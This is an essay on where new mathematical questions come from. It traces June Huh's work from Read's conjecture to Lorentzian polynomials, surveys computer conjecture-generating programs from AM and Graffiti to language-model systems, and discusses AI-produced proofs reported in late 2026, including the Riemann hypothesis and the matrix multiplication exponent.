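Matroids turned out to be part of the definition of Lorentzian polynomials, although it does not mention them. Given a collection of subsets of the same size, one can write each subset as a product of variables and add up the products. Brändén and Huh proved that this sum is Lorentzian exactly when the subsets are the largest independent sets of some matroid. They also found many operations that turn one Lorentzian polynomial into another, which let people build complicated examples from simple ones.

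They used these tools to prove the strongest of several conjectures that Mason made in 1972. The conjecture is that, for every matroid, the proportions of subsets of each size that are independent form a log-concave sequence. For the seven vectors above, all the subsets of sizes zero, one and two are independent, as are 28 of the 35 subsets of size three, so the proportions are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8.

They also partly answered another old question, about a set of edges chosen at random from all the sets in a graph that contain no loop. Jeff Kahn, and separately Geoffrey Grimmett and Peter Winkler, had conjectured that the chance of the chosen set containing two given edges is at most the product of the separate chances of it containing each. Brändén and Huh proved that it is at most twice the product.

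Others besides the pair found this definition. Leonid Gurvits had studied "strongly log-concave" polynomials ten years earlier. Nima Anari, Kuikui Liu, Shayan Oveis Gharan and Cynthia Vinzant, who were interested in fast algorithms for counting, called theirs "completely log-concave". When all the terms have the same degree, the three definitions describe the same polynomials. *Lorentzian polynomials and the independence sequences of graphs* (2024) recounts that Anari's group and the pair independently proved Mason's strongest conjecture. So people working on different problems can arrive at the same fruitful definition, just as they can arrive at the same theorem.

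The definition let Brändén and Huh ask questions that nobody could have stated in 1968, when Read looked at his coefficients. They conjectured that the space of all Lorentzian polynomials with a given degree and number of variables, counting multiples of the same polynomial as one, is shaped like a solid ball. Brändén later proved this in *Spaces of Lorentzian and real stable polynomials are Euclidean balls*, which *Symmetric Lorentzian Polynomials* (2025) lists with several other recent papers on the subject. Brändén and Huh also asked for a Lorentzian polynomial that does not come from the volumes of geometric shapes, but had to leave that question open.

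### Which steps asked and which answered

| Step | Older question it answered | New question it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Read, 1968; Hoggar, 1974 | None | Do the coefficients of every chromatic polynomial follow the pattern? |
| Heron, Rota and Welsh, around 1970 | None | Does it hold for every matroid? |
| Huh, 2010 | Read's conjecture | Can the geometric method reach matroids that do not come from vectors? |
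| Adiprasito and colleagues, 2015 | The Heron–Rota–Welsh conjecture | Does a similar structure lie behind other log-concave sequences? |
| Brändén and Huh, 2019 | Mason's strongest conjecture | What does the space of Lorentzian polynomials look like? |

Each time Huh and his colleagues answered a question, they used something new, and their own next question was about that new thing. Their method of proof led them to ask whether Hodge theory works without a shape. They could see from the Heron–Rota–Welsh conjecture where the first proof fell short, but the conjecture is about coefficients and does not suggest that question.

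A different proof might not have led there. Anari's group proved Mason's strongest conjecture without Hodge theory, by what Kalai calls direct combinatorial reasoning. A count of settled conjectures would score the two proofs equally, even though they led researchers in different directions. Kalai reports that Huh said in a 2015 lecture on the Heron–Rota–Welsh conjecture, "I like the solution even more than the problem." That preference helps explain why he would worry about mathematics in which only answers are valued, since the most original questions in his own work came from studying how an answer worked.

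Huh's record also makes it hard to separate asking questions from solving them. He started with a pattern that Read had spotted by hand, rather than inventing a grand question, and Read did not rank it first among the open problems of his subject. If a machine had proposed the same conjecture in 1968, mathematicians would probably have seen it as a minor curiosity for the next forty years.

The new methods did not settle some of the simplest questions in this area. For example, any set of points in space determines a number of lines and a number of planes. Is the square of the number of lines always at least the number of points times the number of planes? Paul Seymour proved in 1982 that it is if no line contains five of the points, but as of 2022 nobody had proved it in general.

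## How do computers generate conjectures, and what have they found?

Ronald Read found his conjecture by noticing a pattern in worked examples. Computer programs have looked for conjectures in a similar way since the 1970s. They generate candidate statements, test them on examples, and discard any that are false, already known or too easy. They rank the rest by some measure of interest, then either try to prove the best ones or leave that to people.

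### A conjecture from three small graphs

Anyone can work out the average distance and the independence number of a small connected graph. The average distance is the mean number of edges on the shortest route between two vertices. *Automated Conjecturing VII* (2018) defines the independence number as the largest number of vertices with no edge between any two of them.

| Graph | Average distance | Independence number |
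|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 |
| Path with three vertices | 4/3 | 2 |
| Ring of four vertices | 4/3 | 2 |

In the ring, for example, four pairs of vertices are neighbours and two pairs are two steps apart, so the average distance is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2)/6 = 4/3.

A program can now try simple relations between the columns. "The independence number is never more than 2" fits all three rows, but a star with three arms refutes it, because the three outer vertices have no edges between them. "The average distance is never more than the independence number" holds for the star, where the average distance is 3/2 and the independence number is 3. It is also sharp, meaning that some graph makes the two sides equal. The triangle does, so subtracting a positive constant from the independence number would make the bound false. An early version of TxGraffiti, a program for graph theory, ranked its candidates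 only by how many stored graphs made the two sides equal, according to *In Reverie Together* (2025).

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti made this conjecture in the 1980s from a much larger table, without a proof. Fan Chung proved it in 1988, as *On Mean Distance and Girth* (2008) recounts.

### Programs before language models

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM began with elementary ideas about sets. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that it relied on 243 rules of thumb, which Lenat had to write. AM defined the natural numbers and the primes for itself. From computed examples, it conjectured that every number splits into primes in only one way and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The history of such programs in *Generative Logic* (2025) lists both among conjectures made without proofs.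 Mathematicians had known the first for centuries, and the second is Goldbach's conjecture from 1742.

Graffiti was the first program whose conjectures led to published research, according to *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021). Fajtlowicz chose which graphs and quantities to store, the program combined the quantities into inequalities, and other people proved or refuted them. They refuted many, but some of the rest interested leading graph theorists. *The Optimist* (2024) cites a paper by Béla Bollobás and Oliver Riordan on Graffiti's conjectures.

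Programs like these can find simple facts that people have overlooked. TxGraffiti conjectured that if every vertex of a connected graph has the same number r of edges, the graph's independence number is at most its matching number, the largest number of edges with no endpoints in common. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) notes that these two numbers are among the oldest and most thoroughly explored ideas in graph theory. The proof is short. Each vertex in an independent group has r edges leaving the group, and no outside vertex can receive more than r of them, so any k vertices in the group have at least k neighbours between them. By a 1935 theorem of Philip Hall, each vertex in the group can then be paired with a different neighbour outside it. The result is useful because matching numbers are easy to compute and independence numbers generally are not.

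The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni, Ido Kaminer and colleagues presented in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as π and e. People choose the constant and the type of formula. The program calculates both sides to many digits and reports the matches, such as

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

A match to many digits is strong evidence but not a proof, which people have to supply separately.

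Later in 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues published a paper in Nature that used machine learning differently. They suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to its signature, a whole number from a more algebraic description of knots. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. Its predictions were far better than chance, so some relation had to exist, and they then checked which measurements affected the predictions most. The mathematicians in the group used this to form a conjecture, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the new version. The same approach led to a conjecture in representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices. In both cases, people stated the conjecture themselves, after using the network to work out where to look.

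### What language models added

A language model needs no list of permitted quantities, because it was trained on text about most fields of mathematics and can write a statement in any of them, though it can also write many that are of no use. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes a system that started from 40 files of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. According to Das's *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), the system produced over 12,000 candidates, of which about 3,700 were valid and too hard for simple automatic methods. Das also describes an experiment by Jake Chuharski and colleagues in which language models wrote 792 conjectures about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Only about 420 were distinct, and 40 of those survived a search for counterexamples.

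These filters remove false and trivial statements, but they can't detect whether anyone would care about the answer. Developers often don't need them to, because they want the conjectures as practice material for theorem-proving programs. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports a system that conjectured and proved statements in a loop until it rediscovered a research-level theorem, but says the system's statements were "relatively natural to conjecture".

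In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) used two language models to generate problems fit for senior mathematicians. One model wrote problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and the other criticized them until it raised no more objections. The models produced 665 problems across 200 topics. Chen and Jiang report that many were unknown to experts but do not say how many.

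One of the two problems Chen and Jiang chose to print is weaker than it looks. It is about exotic spheres, which match an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. An unbounded space without negative curvature always has a compact core, called its soul, and the problem asks which exotic spheres can be souls and with how many extra dimensions. A soul never has negative curvature itself, and multiplying a sphere without negative curvature by a flat space of any dimension gives a space with that sphere as its soul. The main question is therefore which exotic spheres can be given a geometry without negative curvature. Geometers were already asking that in 1974, when Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found the first example. Chen and Jiang call the problems "not so exciting" and add that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture.

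### Taking the next step from a published theorem

Hilbert observed that mathematicians make new problems by generalizing and combining old ones. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, gave an AI agent a method for doing this. Starting from one paper, the agent follows citations in both directions and records how each theorem changes an earlier one, for example by dropping an assumption or strengthening the conclusion. It then uses these changes to propose a further change. For each of 30 papers, this agent wrote one conjecture, and so did another agent with the same model and budget but without the method.

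One paper was about Wythoff's game, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of two piles, or the same number from both. Whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses from positions such as (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7), which follow a pattern related to the golden ratio. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the pattern returns in the long run, shifted by whole numbers. Both agents tried to extend this result to a family of similar games and found that whole-number shifts failed. The agent without the method went back to the original game. The agent with the method found a 2009 paper by Urban Larsson in which the shifts were fractions, and it proposed one rule for every finite change to every game in the family.

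Three language models compared the two conjectures for each paper. They chose the one from the new method in 50 of 90 comparisons and the other in 29, with 11 ties. They rated the new method's conjectures as more significant but less plausible. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the pairs for those papers, without knowing which agent had written which conjecture, and chose the new method's 8 times. Twelve comparisons are too few to rule out chance, and the models' overall preference could also be due to chance when each paper counts only once. None of the 60 conjectures has been proved.

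Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, tested far more of their conjectures. Their agents develop a statement together with a partial argument for or against it. They change the statement when the argument needs an extra assumption, and keep it only if the argument still lacks a specific step. The group gave 100 of the finished statements, without the partial arguments, to an automated prover for five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues judged that 44 of the unresolved statements were well posed but technically difficult, and that the other 10 had faults such as missing assumptions. The test did not assess whether mathematicians would care about the statements.

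They also tested whether MECA could arrive at results that people had considered worth publishing. They chose 20 papers published after 2023 and, for each, gave the agents seven earlier papers on the same subject. MECA averaged 69 out of 100 for how closely its best conjecture matched the published theorem, compared with 48 for a simpler system that drafted and revised. MECA did worst on the limits of the theorems, such as where they stop being true, with 6 points out of 15.

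In *COMPOSE*, Busbib and Werman (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind on 47,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. Their system predicts a future theorem from the citations around a paper and from related theorems in Mathlib, and they check how well its predictions can be used to find the actual later papers. Such a test rewards questions that people were about to ask anyway. Huh's question about Hodge theory without a shape would probably have scored badly, because he and his colleagues saw no reason to expect the answer to be yes.

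### Finding patterns in new data

*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) automated much of what Davies's group had done by hand. A language model receives a broad goal, generates data with mathematical software and trains a small model to predict something about the data. It then examines the small model to see what the predictions depend on, uses what it finds to form a conjecture and searches for counterexamples. If a counterexample turns up, it revises the conjecture or trains another model. It can attempt a proof at any point.

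They tried the system on five well-known problems from a survey that the combinatorialist Richard Stanley published in 2000. Four of these ask what certain nonnegative whole numbers count. The system did not fully answer any of the five, but it proved new theorems related to four, including proofs of two conjectures that other mathematicians had published earlier in 2026. For the fifth, it mostly rediscovered known results, and a counterexample refuted its proposed extension of one of them.

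The most original result needed human help. It is about numbers that count the nested sequences of spaces, such as a point on a line in a plane, that satisfy given conditions. To show that such a number is zero, one can ignore some of the dimensions and check whether the conditions on the others already contradict each other. The agent kept finding zeros for which this test needed more dimensions, first five, then six, then seven. Zeng and colleagues noticed that this pattern raised a question, and told the agent to stop collecting examples and look for a construction that would work for every size. The agent found one and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough to detect every zero.

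They also tested whether looking inside the small model helps. Two agents received the same predictions, and one also saw how those predictions changed when the researchers swapped part of the model's internal signals between examples. Each agent then wrote a mathematical rule. The rule from the agent that saw the changes worked for 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, compared with 174 for the other agent's rule.

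### Analogies and new definitions

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Moonshine*, describe an agent that starts from a famous problem and moves its central idea elsewhere. They gave it the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about maps made from polynomials. If such a map never flattens or folds space near any point, must it send different points to different places? Moonshine asked this about a simple neural network,

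F(x) = Aσ(Bx + c),

where A and B are matrices, c is a list of numbers, and σ squeezes each number into the range between 0 and 1. It conjectured that F never sends two points to the same place if the determinant of its partial derivatives is positive everywhere.

When the network has as many hidden units as inputs, the proof takes a few lines. Moonshine also found two proofs for one extra unit, each with a different language model. The conjecture is still open for two or more extra units, and there are reasons to doubt it. Sergey Pinchuk showed in 1994 that the same statement is false for polynomials with real numbers. Zeng and colleagues note that Levent Alpöge also found a counterexample to the original Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, using Anthropic's model Claude. On any bounded region, a wide enough network can approximate a map that overlaps itself, so a proof would have to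 use the network's behavior over the whole space.

Das's system, HypothesiX, went further and wrote a new definition. When Das asked it for a "simple yet non-trivial" inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, it responded with a new function, B. The function depends on x and on a number Q that is divisible by 6 but not by the square of any prime. For each remainder r where neither r nor r + 2 shares a prime factor with Q, it takes the smaller of two counts, the primes up to x that leave remainder r when divided by Q and those that leave remainder r + 2. B is the sum of these smaller counts. If Q is 6 and x is 30, the only such r is 5, and r + 2 is 7, which is equivalent to remainder 1. Five primes have remainder 5 and three have remainder 1, so B is 3.

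HypothesiX generated the conjecture that the number of twin pairs up to x is at most B + 2 whenever x is at least 7. Das tested it for Q = 30 and Q = 210, with x up to a million, and found no exception, but it fails when Q is 30,030, the product of all the primes up to 13, and x is 13. Every prime up to 13 divides Q, so B counts none of them and the bound is 2, but there are three twin pairs: 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13. This counterexample does not affect a weaker version that Das proved, in which the bound may depend on Q.

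Das presented this function as progress on the Birch test, which the number theorist Bryan Birch proposed as a version of the Turing test for mathematical discovery. To pass, a machine has to find a concrete structure without human help, and the structure has to be important enough to start new research. Das argues that B could lead to a new method for studying primes. That would be evidence of its importance, but other mathematicians would have to use the function first.

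Tsoukalas and colleagues returned to AM's approach with a program called FERMAT, which has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. For example, one rule turns "x times z equals y" into "x divides y" by requiring only that some z exists. Another can then count the divisors of a number, and a third can fix that count at two, which leaves exactly the primes. FERMAT started from zero, equality and the operation of adding one, and reached addition, multiplication and divisibility. When it began with more arithmetic, it also reached the primes, but by then it had so many possible next steps that it rarely made good use of them.

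All of this is ancient mathematics, so the experiment tests whether a machine can form useful definitions, not whether it can find new ones. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) gives its agents a more advanced task of the same sort, which is to formulate two definitions of the Euler characteristic and relate them. For the surface of a solid, this is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, so a cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians can also define it by counting holes.

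| Work | Output | How it turned out | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang, geometry problems | 665 problems | Many new, by their own account | Problems |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 60 conjectures | None proved | Conjectures |
| Long and colleagues | 100 conjectures | 35 proved, 11 refuted | Conjectures |
| Zeng and colleagues | Conjectures related to five problems | New theorems on four | Conjectures |
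| Chen and Jiang, Moonshine | One main conjecture | Proved in the two narrowest cases | Conjecture |
| Das | A function and 78 conjectures | Some proved, at least one false | Definition and conjectures |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | Definitions and conjectures in arithmetic | Known concepts rediscovered | Definitions and conjectures |

None of these systems has produced a programme like Grothendieck's standard conjectures. It is also hard to find evidence that outside mathematicians have taken up the machines' questions, partly because most of the work is only months old. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) leaves open whether agents can discover important new structures on their own.

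### Can a program measure interest?

When there are thousands of candidates, a program's ranking determines which ones people see. HR, a program that Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, scored concepts with simple formulas. One divided 1 by the number of steps needed to build a concept, so simpler concepts scored higher. Another calculated the share of known examples that fit the concept.

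Tsoukalas and colleagues had language models write such formulas as short programs and improve them over many rounds. Each formula guided FERMAT for a minute at a time, and its score was the number of items FERMAT found from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in a number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT found about 4 items on average with random choices, about 9 with HR's preference for simple concepts, and about 24 with the best evolved formulas. But the scores counted only known mathematics, so the result doesn't show that the formulas would guide FERMAT to something valuable that no textbook contains. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) makes a related criticism, that earlier discovery systems were built to construct mathematical objects and not to choose problems with taste.

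Many newer systems use a language model to judge what is interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of school competition problems with those of 63 people. The average ratings agreed fairly well, but models that reason at length before answering ranked the problems almost the same way for interest as for difficulty. The squared correlation between the two was 0.9 or more for these models, compared with an average of 0.47 for people. If research systems do the same, they will tend to overrate hard questions.

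*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared both approaches with choices mathematicians had already made. People who write files for Mathlib often list the main results at the top, and Gangloff collected 3,205 of these. A formula combining 15 features, such as the length of a theorem's proof and the number of earlier results beneath it, ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same field in 78% of pairs. A language model did about as well when it could see the proof.

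However, a new conjecture has no proof to measure. Gangloff also tried to predict which results in ordinary research papers appeared in the introduction. Predictions based only on measurable features of the statement were right for 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing, while a language model's were right for 67%. The formula was also poor at distinguishing a chosen theorem from close variants of it, and finding the right variant is much of the work of stating a good conjecture.

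Definitions were even harder to judge. Mathlib's contributors also list their main definitions, and for these the formula was right in 61% of pairs and the language model in 55%. The number of later results that used a definition was a better guide, at 68%, but that number isn't available for a new definition, and Gangloff found that a definition's form did not predict its later use. This fits Hilbert's view that a problem's value often becomes clear only afterwards. It also means that the measures work worst for the kind of step that led to Lorentzian polynomials. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by how people and machines later use it.

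## Have AI's results in 2026 opened new questions, or only settled old ones?

On 6 October 2026, a few weeks after Huh's interviews, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. They solve 372 open problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported the next day in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI released more results in November, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

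Testing Huh's doubt about whether AI can ask new mathematical questions requires looking at which questions people can ask now that they could not ask in September, and who thought of them.

### Who asked and who answered

| Question | Who asked it | AI's answer | What came out of it | Who produced that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the unique games conjecture true? | Subhash Khot, 2002 | Yes | An unfamiliar kind of code | AI |
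| Is the local smoothing conjecture about waves true? | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | Yes | Proofs of two other old conjectures, restriction and Kakeya | AI |
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Yes, after a weaker version in October | How far can the weaker version go? | People |
| Is VP different from VNP? | Leslie Valiant, 1979 | Yes | How does the proof get past a known barrier? | People |
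| How fast can anyone multiply matrices? | Researchers after Volker Strassen's work of 1969 | The exponent is 9/4 | A "price" for tensors | AI |
| | | | How low can OpenAI's first method go? | People |
| How many steps does a Fourier transform need? | Researchers since the 1960s | About N√(log N) | A proof that no linear circuit does better | AI |
| Does a short path join any two corners of a polyhedron? | Researchers after Warren Hirsch's question of 1957 | Not always | How long can the shortest path get? (an older question) | People |
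| Is the ordinary four-dimensional sphere the only smooth one? | Twentieth-century topologists | No | Exotic spheres to study | AI |

People posed all eight questions, because the AI companies chose problems that were already famous. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received, so OpenAI must have given it more than 3,700. Such a test can show how well a model answers questions, but it gives the model little chance to ask its own.

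The last two rows are disproofs, which often give people something new to study. OpenAI's six papers of 4 December construct exotic spheres in four dimensions. Topologists who used to ask whether any exist can now ask how many there are and how to tell them apart.

### Answers without clues

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method had needed about N log N steps for N measurements, and OpenAI's October method was slightly faster. OpenAI closed the problem seven weeks later, on 24 November, by publishing a method that takes about N times the square root of log N steps and proving that no linear circuit, which only adds and scales its inputs, can do essentially better.

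The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, remarked that AI now answers questions like this one outright, where people used to collect clues slowly. Such clues helped Huh, whose work on matroids followed a hint in an earlier partial result. When AI goes straight to the answer, people lose those clues, though they can still study the proof.

The proofs that VP differs from VNP show how much may be left to ask about a proof. A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of many products, but the permanent has no minus signs. Circuits that only add and multiply can compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. Valiant asked whether the same is true of the permanent. VP consists of the families of polynomials that circuits this small can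 compute. VNP contains VP, and the permanent is one of its hardest members, so VP and VNP differ exactly if the answer to Valiant's question is no.

Anthropic's model proved on 23 November that the permanent needs circuits of size at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), where c is a constant, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). If c were 1, the bound would be n² when n is 2⁸, n³ when n is 2²⁷ and n⁴ when n is 2⁶⁴. The exponent keeps rising as n grows, so no fixed power of n is enough. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ, far larger than either bound, and the true size is still unknown.

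As far as Aaronson (2026) understood when he wrote *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs compress something in a complicated way and then use diagonalization, an old trick for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. He thought this was how they avoid "natural proofs", a barrier from the 1990s that rules out many arguments of this type. He did not yet know how they get past an algebraic version of another barrier. Twelve minutes after he posted, a reader asked whether that algebraic version exists. An AI proof had therefore led a person to ask a question about the limits of proof methods.

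Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni started to attack this kind of problem with algebraic geometry and the study of symmetry. One of the programme's main target problems has now been solved by other methods, and nobody knows whether the programme would have solved it. Its supporters will need other reasons to pursue the questions it raised.

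### Why 9/4?

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, the ordinary method takes eight multiplications of blocks, but Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes only seven. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

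The record exponent for matrix multiplication fell from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024, according to a list by Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). An AI system from Google DeepMind lowered it slightly further in August 2026. Many researchers believed that the true value was 2, but they had little evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions about it to a sense of how the world should be. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the value was 2, but he had never seen a strong argument for it.

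On 2 October 2026, OpenAI's model reached an exponent of 9/4 for multiplying matrices of complex numbers. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent, ω, is exactly 9/4 over every field. For n = 10,000, the product of two n × n matrices has 100 million entries, and n^(9/4) is a billion. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that earlier lower bounds improved only the constant in front of n², to about 2.5n². The new lower bound is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which exceeds 2.5n² once n is above 625.

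The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. Such an algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly shrink a network that checks whether the words in a list are all different. But OpenAI's companion papers prove a minimum size for such networks, and enough shrinking would go below it. To do the shrinking, the proof gives each tensor, a block of numbers with several indices, a value that behaves like a distance. The three indices of matrix multiplication form a triangle, and the critical arrangement inside it is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4.

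This shows where the number appears in the proof, but people still have to explain why multiplying matrices should have anything to do with tripods, and why the older methods stalled near 2.37. Maier suggests that they stalled because the true value is not 2. That can't be the whole reason, since 2.37 is still well above 2.25. Computer scientists had shown in 2014 that the main identity behind the records could not lower them even to 2.3078, so the October method must contain something that the older ones lacked.

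Specialists were surprised that a lower bound could be proved at all. Aaronson had never expected a proof that ω is above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P differs from NP. Gasarch had thought in October that 2.25 was a "pretty" enough number to be the true value. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he admits that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He compares this to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people long believed impossible without any idea of what a proof of impossibility would look like. Researchers usually don't formulate more questions of a kind they see no way to attack, so the new proof could change what people ask even if they never use its method.

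Some new questions came up in October, between OpenAI's two results. Rafael Pass found an independent proof of the faster method, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote up a proof with an explicit algorithm. Gasarch had thought it unlikely that the exponent could depend on the number system. A result for complex numbers alone made that possibility harder to dismiss, until Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every field. They also asked how far OpenAI's type of argument could go, and proved that it could never give an exponent below 9/4.

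Nobody could have asked this last question in September, because the argument did not exist yet. Huh's own questions also grew out of new proofs. Here an AI system supplied the proof and three people asked about it, which is consistent with his doubt. But their answer soon followed from another result. OpenAI proved that ω is 9/4, so no valid argument of any type could give a lower value.

### What mathematicians learned from the Riemann proofs

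The Riemann zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. Its zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A zero with real part β adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x, and the ripple's height grows roughly like x to the power β. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which would keep the ripples as small as possible.

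One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proves a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the theorem as quoted in *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), no zero of the zeta function or of certain related functions has real part above 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, this allows the number of primes up to 10¹⁶ to differ from its estimate by about 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full hypothesis.

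Number theorists analyzed this proof within two weeks. They had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), but this one works by connecting old ones. The model had used techniques developed by Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł said that most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Number theorists mainly learned that existing ideas reach much further than the people who developed them had thought.

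OpenAI's theorem quickly led to follow-up questions. By 12 October, Liu (2026) had lowered the 7/8 with help from OpenAI's Codex, in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extended the result to larger number systems. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) is about a relative of the old conjecture that a prime always lies between consecutive squares. Eighth powers are a natural choice because near x they are about 8x^(7/8) apart, close to the size of the largest ripple that OpenAI's theorem allows.

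Most of these questions were obsolete in about six weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on fluid equations, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It follows that the 7/8 can be lowered to 1/2, that the de Bruijn–Newman constant is zero (which is equivalent to the hypothesis), and that there is a prime even between consecutive cubes. The October work on larger number systems has lost less of its interest, because Alpöge's theorem covers only the zeta function and its closest relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions.

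Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians have been trying to turn it into something a person can read. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps. The first, which is the hard one, gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The bound holds at every point of a long stretch of numbers, and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. The second step uses analysis to rule out any zero to the right of 1/2, because its contribution to the sums would oscillate and eventually exceed the bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left.

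The ceiling comes from chains of about √x "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge modeled this on an older proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis. That proof uses a function that vanishes several times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, so the chains provide one. Alpöge says he brought the analogy and Claude proposed the length of the chains, a suggestion he thought would astonish other mathematicians.

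Rubinstein (2026) had a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ready two days after the announcement. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, then gave a short derivation that needs the prime sums only at fourth powers. She did not derive the arithmetic bound either, so people now have a readable account of everything except that bound, which is what makes the proof work.

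Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne explain the proof. Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, so they will have to learn mostly from the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, judged that the proof was too long and rough to tell whether it contains ideas for other fields. He also reports that mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is also correct, they will be able to compare the questions that the two approaches lead people to ask.

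### Questions that may have come from machines

The day before OpenAI's October release, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT predicted that mathematicians would still be needed to "formulate and prioritize questions" even if AI became so strong that human help with research made little difference. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they added that AI may eventually become better than mathematicians at this too. Much of the work since then has followed the division of labour they expected. In *Arithmetic truncations of a theta correlation* (2026), for example, Sun formulated the questions about the zeta function, and ChatGPT worked out many of the estimates.

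In other projects, AI has done more than technical work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find the network of least total weight connecting a set of points, a problem people had been stuck on for decades. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas "entirely", with minimal intellectual intervention from them, but the question was an old one.

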